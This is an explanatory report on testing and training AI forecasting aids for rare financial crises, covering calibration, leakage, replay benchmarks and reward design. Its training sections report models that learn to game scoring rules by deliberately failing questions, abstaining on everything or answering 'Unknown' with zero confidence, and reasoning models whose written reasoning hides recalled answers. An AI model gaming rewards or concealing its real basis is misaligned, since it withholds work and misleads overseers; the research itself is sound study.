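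The questions also have to be independent, and questions about crises often aren't. Fifty questions about fifty banks in one country are close to a single question if a panic would hit all the banks. If 50 independent events each have a 2 percent chance of happening, there is a 36 percent chance that none of them happens. That chance rises to 90 percent if the events come in five groups of ten and the events in each group always happen together.

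A good pooled result can hide large errors that cancel out, as in the earlier example of ten payment-company runs and ten bank runs. Pooling is a good way to catch an aid that understates rare risks in general, but it can't show that the aid is right about payment companies.

### Leaving one crisis out

A tester with only a handful of past crises can hide one, let the model study the rest, ask it to forecast the hidden one, and repeat this for every crisis. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) used this approach with AI systems that attempt hacking tasks, asking language models to estimate one system's success rate from the results of the others. The estimates were well calibrated, but the models' ranges around them contained the true value only 39 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the set of tasks. That is a bad sign for forecasts based on few precedents, where the range matters more than the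 central estimate.

The method fails on the minister's two runs. Each run predicts the other perfectly, so the test gives its best possible score to the most overconfident rule, that such runs always need a guarantee.

Another flaw appears with more cases. If five of ten runs needed a guarantee and the tester hides one of those five, four of the remaining nine needed one, or 44 percent. If she hides one that didn't, the figure is five of nine, or 56 percent. A model that sensibly forecasts the base rate of the remaining runs will therefore give a lower probability to every run that needed a guarantee than to every run that didn't. Its Brier score is 0.31, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting 50 percent.

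*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) found the same effect in standard statistical models. On random data, a common type of model scored 23 percent on average at telling cases apart, when chance would give 50 percent. The paper's remedy is to remove a random second case whose outcome is opposite to the hidden case's, so that the remaining cases always have the same base rate. This works well with dozens of cases, but the minister's staff can't use it because they have no payment-company run with the opposite outcome.

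Economists who build early-warning models for financial crises pool data from many countries, because each country has had so few crises. *Toward robust early-warning models* (2015) hides larger blocks of data from the model instead of single observations, partly because leaving out one at a time can make the choice of model unstable. A crisis that spreads across borders also belongs in one block, because if a tester hides Ireland's 2008 crisis but leaves in Iceland's, the model has already learned from much of the same event.

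A list made up entirely of crises creates a more basic problem, because a model that always predicts disaster will do very well on it. In *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared a forecaster who made the best use of the available information with one who added 2.5 to each of those forecasts. The exaggerator's average squared error was about ten times as large over all the outcomes (6.96 against 0.67), but smaller on the most extreme 5 percent (1.61 against 2.12). *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that forecasters who expect a review only after a catastrophe have a reason to exaggerate.

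The tester therefore also needs quiet cases, such as weeks when a payment company looked shaky but nothing happened. Records tend to leave these cases out.

### Scoring the steps of a crisis

A single bank run raises many smaller questions, such as whether customers will withdraw more than 5 percent of balances tomorrow or whether the central bank will agree to lend. A ten-day run could easily supply fifty questions that can each be answered within a day, and an aid's forecasts on them would help show whether it understands how a run develops. But because the answers all come from the same run, they are much less informative than fifty answers from separate runs.

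Skill at predicting the next step may also not extend to predicting the final outcome. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave language models the first 12 weeks of case counts from 1,339 measles seasons in American states between 1928 and 1962, and asked them for a range of likely values in later weeks. Two weeks ahead, models that did better on general AI benchmarks also forecast better, with a rank correlation of 0.64. At 16 and 20 weeks the relationship reversed, with correlations of about −0.4. A tester who scored only the two-week forecasts would have tended to pick the wrong models for the longer ones.

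The models were given these counts without being told what they measured. When the researchers told them that the numbers described a communicable disease, most of the reversal at 20 weeks disappeared. An aid advising on a real run of counts would have that context, so the measles result probably overstates the danger.

### Checking that forecasts cohere

Some errors can be found before any outcome is known, by checking whether an aid's probabilities are consistent with each other. If an aid gives a 40 percent chance that customers will withdraw more than 30 percent of balances, and a 50 percent chance that the company will need a guarantee if they do, it can't consistently put the overall chance of a guarantee at 10 percent, because the first two estimates imply at least 20 percent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) lists several tests of this kind, including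 one that uses quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran ten such checks on models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured each contradiction by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the model. This measure is well suited to rare events. By their formula, giving an event a 2 percent chance of happening and a 99.9 percent chance of not happening is a slightly worse contradiction than giving 50 and 60 percent.

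Models that contradicted themselves less also tended to have better Brier scores. For some checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9, but other checks were hardly informative. Paleka and colleagues then wrote a program that adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks the program was designed for, but they did no better on the other checks and were no more accurate.

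Coherence therefore seems to be more a symptom of good forecasting than a cause of it. The evidence for this comes from ordinary questions, whose outcomes were known. A coherent forecaster can also be badly wrong. The skeptical adviser who put the chance of a guarantee at 55 percent and the pessimistic one who put it at 95 percent were both coherent.

### Does skill on common questions carry over?

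Good calibration on thousands of everyday forecasts would not show a ministry that it can trust an aid in a crisis. Calibration might carry over from common questions to rare ones, but the everyday questions are very unlike crises. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, 76 percent of the events were sports. Football results to which a model assigns a 60 percent chance may happen about 60 percent of the time, even if the same model assigns a 0.1 percent chance to a rare event when it should assign 2 percent.

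Merrill and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, which is discouraging. They had computer players compete in an empire-building strategy game, then described each game partway through and asked language models how it would develop. More capable models forecast better on yes-or-no questions (correlation 0.45) but worse when they gave ranges for the same kinds of quantities at the longest horizon (correlation −0.42).

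The problem was in the upper estimates. More capable models recognized accelerating growth sooner and raised their upper estimates to follow it, so they were further off when the growth collapsed. In one real case, Brazil's hyperinflation in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilize prices but still followed the trend and gave a central estimate about seven million times too high.

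This pattern appeared where growth accelerated and then broke, but the researchers found no sign of it in influenza, so it doesn't apply to every rare event. They chose their housing, hyperinflation and Covid-19 data because a break had occurred, which makes following the trend look worse than it usually is. The measles data and the games don't have that problem. A bank run also accelerates and then stops, so it could plausibly cause the same mistake, but nobody has tested that.

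A ministry should therefore not rely on yes-or-no scores alone. It could also ask an aid for a range of how much money customers will withdraw, and score the whole range.

### When the model knows how the crisis ended

Testing an aid on famous past crises would supply many more cases, but a language model's training data probably includes their outcomes, a problem called leakage. A model that "forecasts" the 2008 collapse of Lehman Brothers may only be reproducing accounts of it from that data.

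Testers have tried telling models to ignore what they know. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models about 200 questions whose answers came before their training data ended and about 275 whose answers came after. Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.23 and 0.24. The models scored 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. Telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023 closed just 48 percent of the gap.

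It closed 91 percent of the gap on business questions but only 33 percent on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because models' training data includes much more about elections and wars. This is a problem for testing on crises, which are among the best-documented events.

Reading the model's reasoning doesn't solve the problem. The models trained to reason at length mentioned later events in barely 1 percent of their answers, yet they had larger gaps than the other models. They apparently reached the remembered answer through arguments that showed no sign of the memory, so a tester who checked only the reasoning would have passed them.

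Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found the same difficulty with prose in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* They asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books of 1905 to 1914, and a program that estimates when a text was written from its style dated most of the results to the twenty-first century. When they asked models to answer questions as someone in 1914 would, up to a fifth of the answers included remarks that something was not yet known in 1914. Further training on a few hundred old passages helped, but expert readers could still often pick out the genuine text.

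Another option is to remove names and dates from the description of a crisis, as Merrill and colleagues did with their measles counts. But this also removes knowledge an adviser would have in a real crisis, and their results changed when they put some of it back.

### Replaying recent events

A cleaner test uses events that happened after the model's training data ended and lets the model read only the news available at the time. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides an environment for this, built from 1,568 events on the prediction market Polymarket and 18.8 million dated news articles. A model forecasts each event on several dates, and each time it can search only articles published by then. Because the environment stores the outcomes, a tester can score the forecasts immediately and rerun the same event with another model.

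Ye and colleagues tested 12 models on 230 events. Access to the news improved every model's Brier score, and forecasts improved as each event unfolded. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.546, which was worse than the market's 0.498. This version of the score sums the squared errors over every possible outcome, so its maximum is 2. The market may have had information that the news archive lacked.

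Replay is an advance in testing how a forecaster responds to news, but Forecast-Dojo is poorly suited to testing forecasts of rare crises. Its events all took place between June 2025 and June 2026, and one year contains few crises. It will also become less useful over time, because the training data of later models will include the outcomes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that restricting inputs by date doesn't prevent every leak, since later knowledge can also enter through the choice of questions or revised records.

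The way Ye and colleagues selected events is a bigger problem for this purpose. To avoid trivial questions, they dropped events where the market had already given the actual outcome a probability close to 100 percent. Suppose the market correctly gave each of 1,000 possible crises a 2 percent chance, and the filter's cutoff was 98 percent. The filter would drop the 980 crises that didn't happen and keep the 20 that did. An aid that always predicted disaster would get a perfect score. Anyone using the environment to test forecasts of rare events would have to restore the dropped questions.

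### A model that stops in 1913

Researchers can also train a model only on text from before the crisis. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on English books, speeches and court records from 1700 to 1913. Its training text ends after the American banking panic of 1907 and before the bank runs of the 1930s, so a tester could supply the panic as a precedent and ask about the later runs. In principle, she could use every crisis of the past hundred years, whereas with a current model she could use only crises from the months since its training ended.

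Luo and colleagues taught the model to answer questions using answers built almost entirely from words in the old documents, to avoid bringing in modern knowledge. They then asked it about well-known events. The best version gave the right year and a correct account for only 6 percent of the events before its cutoff and 0.1 percent of those after it.

The few leaks occurred because library records sometimes date a journal by the year its first volume appeared, so later volumes got through the filter. Luo and colleagues traced the model's knowledge of Czechoslovakia's founding in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to such volumes. Talkie-1930, a larger model built by another team with a cutoff of 1930, recalled 34 percent of earlier events but could also name the US president in 1936.

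A model that can recall 6 percent of the famous events from before its training cutoff is a weak substitute for the one a ministry would use. Bad forecasts of the 1930s bank runs might result from how little it had learned about earlier panics, and even if it forecast them well, the ministry would still have to test its own model.

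## How could a model be trained to flag thin precedent?

A developer can create as many thin records as she likes by hiding evidence from a model, even though she can't produce extra financial crises to test a decision aid on. Several research groups have trained models in roughly this way on questions about medicine, mathematics and general knowledge. None used historical precedents, so applying their results to the minister's two runs takes some guesswork.

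### Why models learn to guess

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model answers many questions, a program scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The usual score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an exam that gives no credit for a blank. A model with a 10 percent chance of being right scores 0.1 on average by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know", so it learns to guess.

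Most public tests give no points for admitting ignorance, so a model that did so would drop in the rankings. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the popular tests award points, and think that adding a few new tests of honesty would achieve little.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also explains why a model lacks some answers. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, so it can only know the birthdays it has read. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper predicts that a model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. The details of an obscure crisis are probably similar. A model might describe the better-known of the minister's two bank runs accurately and invent the bank's cash reserves in the other, with no change in tone.

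### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the score. Their model gives an answer and then its confidence q that the answer is right. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

A model could be trained with the usual reward for being right, minus a penalty equal to the Brier score of its stated confidence. Suppose the model is right 60 percent of the time on a kind of question. If it states 95 percent, the penalty is 0.05² when it is right and 0.95² when it is wrong, or about 0.36 on average. If it states 60 percent, the average penalty is 0.24, the lowest possible.

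An honest model's average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², where p is its chance of being right. This rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The table gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

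| Training | Error on the practiced kind of question | Error on six other sets of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward lowered accuracy on the practiced questions by less than one percentage point. On the other sets, training for correctness alone worsened the model's calibration. Training with the calibration reward roughly halved the untrained model's calibration error on those sets, but the remaining error still averaged 21 points.

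Other groups have had mixed results with the same reward. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used an algebraically identical formula and reduced calibration error from 0.38 to 0.05. The share of wrong answers in which the model stated more than 70 percent confidence fell from 89 percent to 4 percent. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics with the reward and found calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.29 on mathematical tests, some harder than those Damani's group had used. One of the models was also seven points less accurate than with ordinary training. In theory the calibration term shouldn't reduce accuracy, but in practice training doesn't always find the best policy.

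### Rewards that teach a model to be wrong

Small changes to the formula can ruin it. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small models with many different rewards. The table shows how often one of these models answered correctly after training, again on questions with some paragraphs missing.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
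|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63 percent | 43 percent | 21 percent |
| Correctness minus the Brier score | 63 percent | 42 percent | 20 percent |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53 percent | 23 percent | 10 percent |
| Correctness minus the logarithmic score | 20 percent | 6 percent | 2 percent |
| Minus the Brier score, with nothing for correctness | 0 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |

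If the reward consists only of the penalty, a model's safest policy is to give a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence, which is perfectly calibrated. Doubling the Brier penalty has a milder version of the same effect. If p is the probability that the model answers correctly, the average reward for an honest attempt becomes p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is less than one half. The model therefore gets a higher reward by deliberately failing any question it would probably get wrong. With the logarithmic penalty, this happens whenever p is below about 65 percent. In training, one model started answering "Unknown" with zero confidence.

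The logarithmic score is good at exposing underestimates of rare risks, and it is safe when somebody else has fixed the question. If the minister asks for the chance that this company will need a guarantee, any proper scoring rule will reward the model for reporting its true estimate. The logarithmic score is dangerous when the model chooses its own answer, as when the minister asks it to name the best precedent and state its confidence in that choice. The model could then score well by naming a precedent it expects to be wrong and reporting almost no confidence in it.

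Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models mostly leaned in the direction the formulas predicted. A finance ministry might want an aid that leans toward underconfidence. But the most cautious reward they tried cut accuracy on the easy problems in one mathematics dataset from 53 to 33 percent.

### Teaching confidence to follow the evidence

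A forecast of 75 percent could be based on two runs or on two hundred. The two forecasts would differ in their weight of evidence, which is the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability. A model can ignore this weight and still be calibrated overall if its errors when evidence is scarce and when it is plentiful cancel out, like the errors on payment companies and banks in the earlier example.

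Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, set out to fix this. They call the set of evidence a model has in front of it when it must answer its evidence state, and they want confidence to change by as much as the chance of success does whenever the evidence state changes. Their method, SuffiCE, has four steps:

1. Take a question with a known answer and make several versions of it, each with different pieces of the evidence.
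2. Have a frozen copy of the model answer each version ten times, and record the share it gets right.
3. Show each version to the copy in training and ask whether the information is enough to answer correctly. It replies with one letter for "answer now" or another for "seek more information", and the probability it gives to "answer now" counts as its confidence.
4. Adjust this copy until its confidence matches the share of right answers from step 2.

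Some of the questions require a chain of facts. One asks whom the first convert to Southeast Asia's most common religion appointed as arbitrator. The model needs one paragraph to learn that the religion is Islam, another to learn that the convert was Ali, and a third to learn whom Ali appointed. The researchers replaced each missing paragraph with an irrelevant one so the model couldn't judge the evidence by its length.

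On chain questions without the last paragraph, the untrained model's confidence averaged 0.71, although it answered only 6 percent correctly. Each extra paragraph had apparently raised its confidence, whether or not it settled the answer. After training, its confidence was 0.16 and rose only when the deciding paragraph appeared.

One of their medical cases is closer to the minister's problem, because some of the evidence is suggestive but not decisive. A two-day-old boy is vomiting and has a swollen abdomen. An X-ray suggests a bowel obstruction, which could have several causes, and a biopsy then identifies a disease of the nerves in the bowel wall. With the X-ray but no biopsy, the model named the disease in four of ten tries, and its confidence fell from 0.99 before training to 0.51 after. With the biopsy, it was right every time, and the trained model's confidence was 0.97.

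Across four models and three sets of questions, SuffiCE cut the Brier score by 20 to 60 percent compared with the untrained models. Li and colleagues also trained one model only on questions with complete evidence, and it did worse on every measure, even with the same number of training steps. Models therefore seem to learn the skill from seeing the same question with different evidence.

The same study found that one model can be trained to assess another's evidence. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters learned to predict when the larger Kimi K2.6 would answer correctly, about as well as Kimi itself predicted this after the same training. A ministry that can't retrain a commercial model could perhaps use a separate model to check it.

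SuffiCE trains a model to detect when a deciding fact is missing. Thin precedent is harder to teach because there is no deciding fact, and the right answer is itself a probability. In the minister's case, finding a missing paragraph wouldn't settle whether the run will stop. A third run on record would only move Laplace's forecast from 0.75 to 0.80 or 0.60, depending on how that run ended.

### Teaching a model to abstain

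Abstention means declining to answer, or asking for more information, instead of guessing. Tan and colleagues describe a grading scheme from Kalai's group that would encourage abstention. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With t at 75 percent, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering has a better expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 75 percent.

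Rewarding a model for abstaining can teach it to abstain every time. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for success, 0 for an error and c points for a safe fallback such as "I don't know". With c at 0.4, a small language model doing mathematics learned to abstain on every problem. In a maze where an agent could give up and walk to a safe square, ordinary training taught it to always do so at every value of c they tried from 0.3 upward.

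A beginner solves few problems, so giving up pays better at first. Once it always gives up, it never produces the occasional success it would need to learn from. Arora and colleagues therefore had the training maximize

(1 − c) ln P(success) + c ln P(no error).

As the chance of success approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so training strongly pushes a model that always abstains to start trying again.

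With this change, a model at its most cautious setting gave wrong answers to 8.9 percent of problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. When the reward encouraged it to attempt every problem, it got 79.1 percent wrong. The share it solved was only 3.1 percentage points lower at the cautious setting. These figures imply that it abstained on nearly three quarters of the problems, most of which it would otherwise have got wrong.

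A model can also flag its uncertainty and still answer. Guo and colleagues trained one to write a short marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and nothing with it. Under this scoring, using the marker gives a higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is below 57 percent. In one test, a system that used the markers to decide when to look something up caught 88 percent of the wrong answers, up from 15 percent before training.

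This kind of flag suits the minister better than abstention does. An aid should refuse to guess how much cash the first payment company held, because somebody can look that up. But she has to decide about the guarantee whether or not the aid answers, and an aid that refuses every question with fewer than ten precedents will avoid mistakes but be no help in a crisis. If the aid marked the point where it relies on a precedent, it could continue and she could see which step is weak.

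### Training on real forecasts

The rewards can also come from real events. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 prediction-market events from Forecast-Dojo. As in the earlier tests, the model searched dated news and forecast each event on several dates, but this time it was rewarded according to each forecast's Brier score. One outcome could therefore teach the model how confident to be both when it had little news and when it had a lot.

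On later events, the score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Spreading the probability evenly over the outcomes would have scored 0.771. The trained model was still less accurate than the market. A version trained on only one date per event scored 0.668. Training on several dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, when evidence is usually scarcest.

Ye and colleagues then gave different models the same articles, to find out whether the trained model was better at searching or at judging what it found. Better use of the same articles improved the score by about 0.06, compared with 0.011 to 0.016 from better articles. So most of the gain came from turning evidence into probabilities, which is the skill the minister needs.

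The paper also reports that a standard piece of training software can undo the benefit of a proper scoring rule. The software compares several attempts at the same question and divides the differences between their rewards by how much the rewards vary. Suppose the true chance of a guarantee is 75 percent and the model's forecasts cluster around that figure. Under the Brier score, the rewards vary three times as much when no guarantee follows as when one does. The division therefore gives cases without a guarantee a third of the weight of cases with one, and by the paper's formula the training pushes the model toward 90 percent. Once it gets there, the same calculation pushes it toward 96 percent. In the experiments, models trained with the division picked the most likely outcome about as often as models trained without it, but their probabilities were too extreme, so a developer who checked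 only accuracy would have missed the problem.

AlphaBet learns from events people bet on, and few of these are crises. Each event also has only one outcome, so the training can reward a good probability but can't test whether the model correctly estimated the uncertainty in that probability.

### Cheaper remedies

A ministry that can't train a model can rescale the model's stated confidence instead. If an aid is right 60 percent of the time when it states 90 percent confidence, software can replace the 90 with 60. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits a curve with two adjustable numbers to past results. It provided most of the improvement in some of the SuffiCE tests. On emergency-room cases, for example, it lowered Kimi K2.6's Brier score from 0.219 to 0.124, and SuffiCE reached 0.105.

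Rescaling a model's confidence scores keeps their order, so it can't help if the order is wrong. For example, one question was when the party that Alaska usually votes for took control of the US Senate. With two of the three necessary paragraphs, the untrained model's confidence was 0.50 and none of its ten answers was right. With all three, its confidence fell to 0.11, though two of the ten were right. Rescaling would still leave the unanswerable version with the higher score. SuffiCE put the two versions in the right order, giving 0.02 with two paragraphs and 0.19 with all three.

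The curve also has to come from past results. A ministry could fit it to everyday questions, but would need a separate curve for each model. With the same prompt, Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident on all three sets of questions, while Kimi K2.6 was underconfident on all three.

Asking for several estimates in one reply takes even less compute, but the evidence is discouraging. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) described a man who spends his weekends watching birds and asked a GPT-6.1 model how likely he was to be a truck driver who belonged to a birdwatching club. The model answered 2 percent. When asked for five weighted estimates, it gave figures from 0.5 to 5 percent, with a weighted average of 1.9 percent. Those five figures come from one reply and aren't independent, but an official could mistake them for a range of opinion.

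On Jhang's problems, which had calculable answers, asking the model for weights as well as estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. The increase was almost the same whether Jhang then used the weights or ignored them, so the request itself caused the harm. Having the model work through the arithmetic brought the error close to the minimum. This is compatible with the earlier finding that a "Bayesian Reasoning" prompt made forecasts worse, because Jhang's problems supplied every number, whereas a model forecasting a real event has to make up its own prior.

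Training a model to give several answers works better than just asking for them. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) had models list three possible diagnoses for a patient, each with a probability. A model trained to give one answer averaged 0.49 correct diagnoses per patient when asked for three, while a model trained to give three averaged 0.77. However, the second model's top choice was right only 43 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the first.

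### A proposed training design

Nobody appears to have trained a model to recognize thin historical precedent as such. The following design is a proposal that combines parts of the work above:

1. A program invents families of crises, such as runs on several kinds of firm. For each family it draws an average rate at which runs need help, a spread between kinds of firm, a true rate for each kind, and then individual runs.
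2. A language model writes up each run as a short report, with names, dates and irrelevant details.
3. The model in training reads one, two, twenty or two hundred runs on the kind of firm in question, along with some runs on related kinds.
4. It states the chance that the next run will need help, and a range that it is 95 percent sure contains the true rate.
5. The program scores the chance against the next run and the range against the true rate.

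The range matters because more evidence can rightly move a forecast closer to 50 percent. Laplace's rule gives 75 percent after two runs that both needed help, but 50 percent after two hundred runs of which half needed help. A developer who simply rewarded lower confidence on thin records would therefore teach the model the wrong lesson. The range correctly shrinks as the record grows, from 70 points to 14.

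A standard score for a 95 percent range is its width plus 40 times the distance by which the true rate falls outside it. Lower scores are better, and the best policy is to state one's real 95 percent range. The table gives the expected scores for three policies if all rates are equally likely beforehand.

| Policy | Two runs, both needed help | Two hundred runs, half needed help |
|---|---|---|
| State the real 95 percent range | 0.78 | 0.16 |
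| Always say "anywhere from 0 to 100 percent" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always give a range of 10 points either side of the forecast | 3.2 | 0.20 |

Hedging on everything does little harm when the record is thin but a lot when it isn't. The training therefore has to include plenty of good records, or the model will learn to hedge every time, much as Arora's models learned to give up. The training also needs families in which a single case is enough, like a bag of marbles that are all one color, because a model that had learned only to count cases would fail on those.

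After training, the developer would change one thing at a time and compare the model's answers with exact calculations. In the earlier pooling example, the average rate was 60 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points between kinds of firm. Given two runs on the right kind of firm, both of which needed help, the correct 95 percent range is about 36 to 96 percent. If the developer removes those runs, the model's range should widen to about 19 to 93 percent. It should widen by just as much if she replaces them with runs on another kind of firm, however similar the reports sound, provided the model already knows the family's average and spread. Ten reports on one run should count as one run. A report that a minister issued a guarantee should count for less than one with evidence that the company couldn't have survived without it.

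Researchers have tried parts of this. In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (2026), Linlu Qiu and colleagues trained models to copy the predictions of a program that applied Bayes' theorem exactly, and the skill carried over to other tasks. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) explores a related idea, which is to get training material from programs that include chance.

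A developer who used a bigger chatbot to teach a model to grade thin precedents could get excellent training figures and a model with all the chatbot's faults. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), some models learned from an exact or approximate Bayesian program and others from a large language model. The language model solved only 0.2 percent of one kind of puzzle and 8 percent of another, yet the models it taught matched its moves more closely than the other models matched their teachers' moves, because the language model's moves were the easiest to predict.

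### Would the skill carry over to a real crisis?

All of this training uses questions with known answers. A model could learn to lower its confidence about trivia, diagnoses and invented runs without becoming any less confident about real runs.

The best evidence comes from an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a model on one set of medical cases and tested it on another. The model had answered about 80 percent of the emergency-room cases correctly and 50 percent of the exam cases. Training on either set made it better at ranking the cases in the other by how likely it was to get them right. But its level of confidence stayed close to the level that suited the set it was trained on. After training on the exam cases, its confidence was too low on the emergency-room cases, and its Brier score on them was worse than with no training (0.167 against 0.124).

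Other results fit this pattern of partial transfer. Arora's model was trained to abstain using only mathematics questions. At its most cautious setting, it was still better than an ordinary chatbot of the same size at recognizing unanswerable questions about history, medicine and other subjects, but at a less cautious setting it was worse. AlphaBet improved on events later than those in its training data, but they were the same kind of event.

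An aid trained this way would therefore probably be better at telling the minister which of two records is thinner than at giving her a correct range. Even that is uncertain, because two sets of medical cases are far more like each other than like a bank run.

Another weakness of invented families is that they follow whatever rules the developer gave them. Real customers react to the last guarantee, and runs that stopped by themselves go missing from archives. The developer can build in both effects, but she has to guess how common they are. Her mix of families then acts as a prior. If half of them follow a strict law, the model will start, like Haldane's adviser, with even odds that every run needs help.

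She could use this weakness to measure how thin a precedent is by training several copies of the model on different mixes and comparing their forecasts. If reasonable mixes lead to very different forecasts from the same record, the precedent is thin by definition. Apart from the raw frequency, the methods in the earlier table of priors give forecasts from 0.60 to 0.94 after two runs that both needed help, but after twenty such runs their forecasts would all fall between 0.91 and 1.00. This is also a proposal, and copies of one model may share errors that changing the mix would not reveal.

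A developer could partly test the model on real records that started thin and later grew. She could show it the first two launches of a new type of rocket, or the first two trials of a new class of drug, and check whether its 95 percent range contained the success rate over the next hundred. She would need a few hundred such records that the model hadn't read about to find out whether its ranges contain the later rate 95 percent of the time.

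## What should the advice look like when precedent is thin?

Even if an aid's ranges were always right, it would have to present them in a form that a minister can use during a run. She may need to know how much evidence supports a forecast before deciding whether to act tonight or find out more first.

### Two advisers who both say 50 percent

Two advisers each put the chance of heads on a coin's next toss at 50 percent. The first has watched her coin land a thousand times, half of them heads, while the second has never seen hers tossed and has no idea whether it is fair. In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes described this kind of difference as one in the weight of evidence. New evidence may raise or lower a probability, he wrote, but either way it gives people more to base that probability on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses a similar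 pair of coins to explain why some philosophers think a single probability leaves something out.

An aid can report the weight of its evidence by stating how far one more case would move its forecast. Under Laplace's rule, one more case moves a forecast based on n cases to one of two figures 1/(n + 3) apart. Those figures are 33 and 67 percent for the adviser who has seen no tosses, and 49.95 and 50.05 percent for the one who has seen a thousand. The minister could understand "75 percent, and one more run would move this to 60 or 80" without knowing any statistics. If 150 of 200 past runs had needed a guarantee, the forecast would also be about 75 percent, but one more run would move it by less than half a point.

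The drawback is that a forecast can also be hard to move because the forecaster is stubborn. The skeptical adviser from earlier, whose opinion counted for as much as twenty runs, puts the chance at 55 percent and would move only to 52 or 57 after a third run. She looks well informed but has seen the same two runs as everyone else. The aid should therefore also give the number of cases behind its forecast.

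The width of a range is also a poor measure of the weight of evidence. After two runs that both needed help, the 95 percent interval for the true rate is 29 to 99 percent. If a third run then stops by itself, the minister has more evidence, but the interval widens slightly, to 19 to 93 percent. A wide range is also reasonable when two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, even though both gave evidence.

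### A number, a range or no number

Keynes argued that some probabilities can't be given a number, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* recounts. The economist Frank Knight argued that many business situations are too unusual to have known odds. Spitz and Desbiey, in *The future of risk and insurability in the era of systemic disruption*, apply this to insurance today and advise organizations to prepare for many outcomes instead of trying to predict one.

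The philosopher Adam Elga has an example that makes refusing to give a probability look sensible. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Laplace's rule gives a 60 percent chance that the next object will be toothpaste, but it is hard to believe that this figure means anything.

An aid that refuses to give a number leaves the official to supply one, as the American health secretary did in 1976 when he heard that the chance of a pandemic was "unknown". People can also estimate more than they expect about events with no precedent. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that the US government sends to terrorism insurers, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The insurers have to estimate their losses, though nothing like it has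 ever happened. The paper proposes that one team write many such scenarios and a separate team of underwriters estimate the losses and probabilities.

Losses are probably easier to estimate than likelihood, because insurers know which buildings and workers they cover. Similarly, the minister's staff may agree on roughly what a collapse would cost even if they can't agree on how likely it is.

A single probability is useful when several people with different stakes will read the same forecast. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) uses a decision model to argue that a forecast with new information will help at least one farmer if the farmers' situations differ enough. Given a 40 percent chance that the company needs a guarantee, the minister could be right to do nothing yet, and one of the company's lenders could be right to call in its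 loan.

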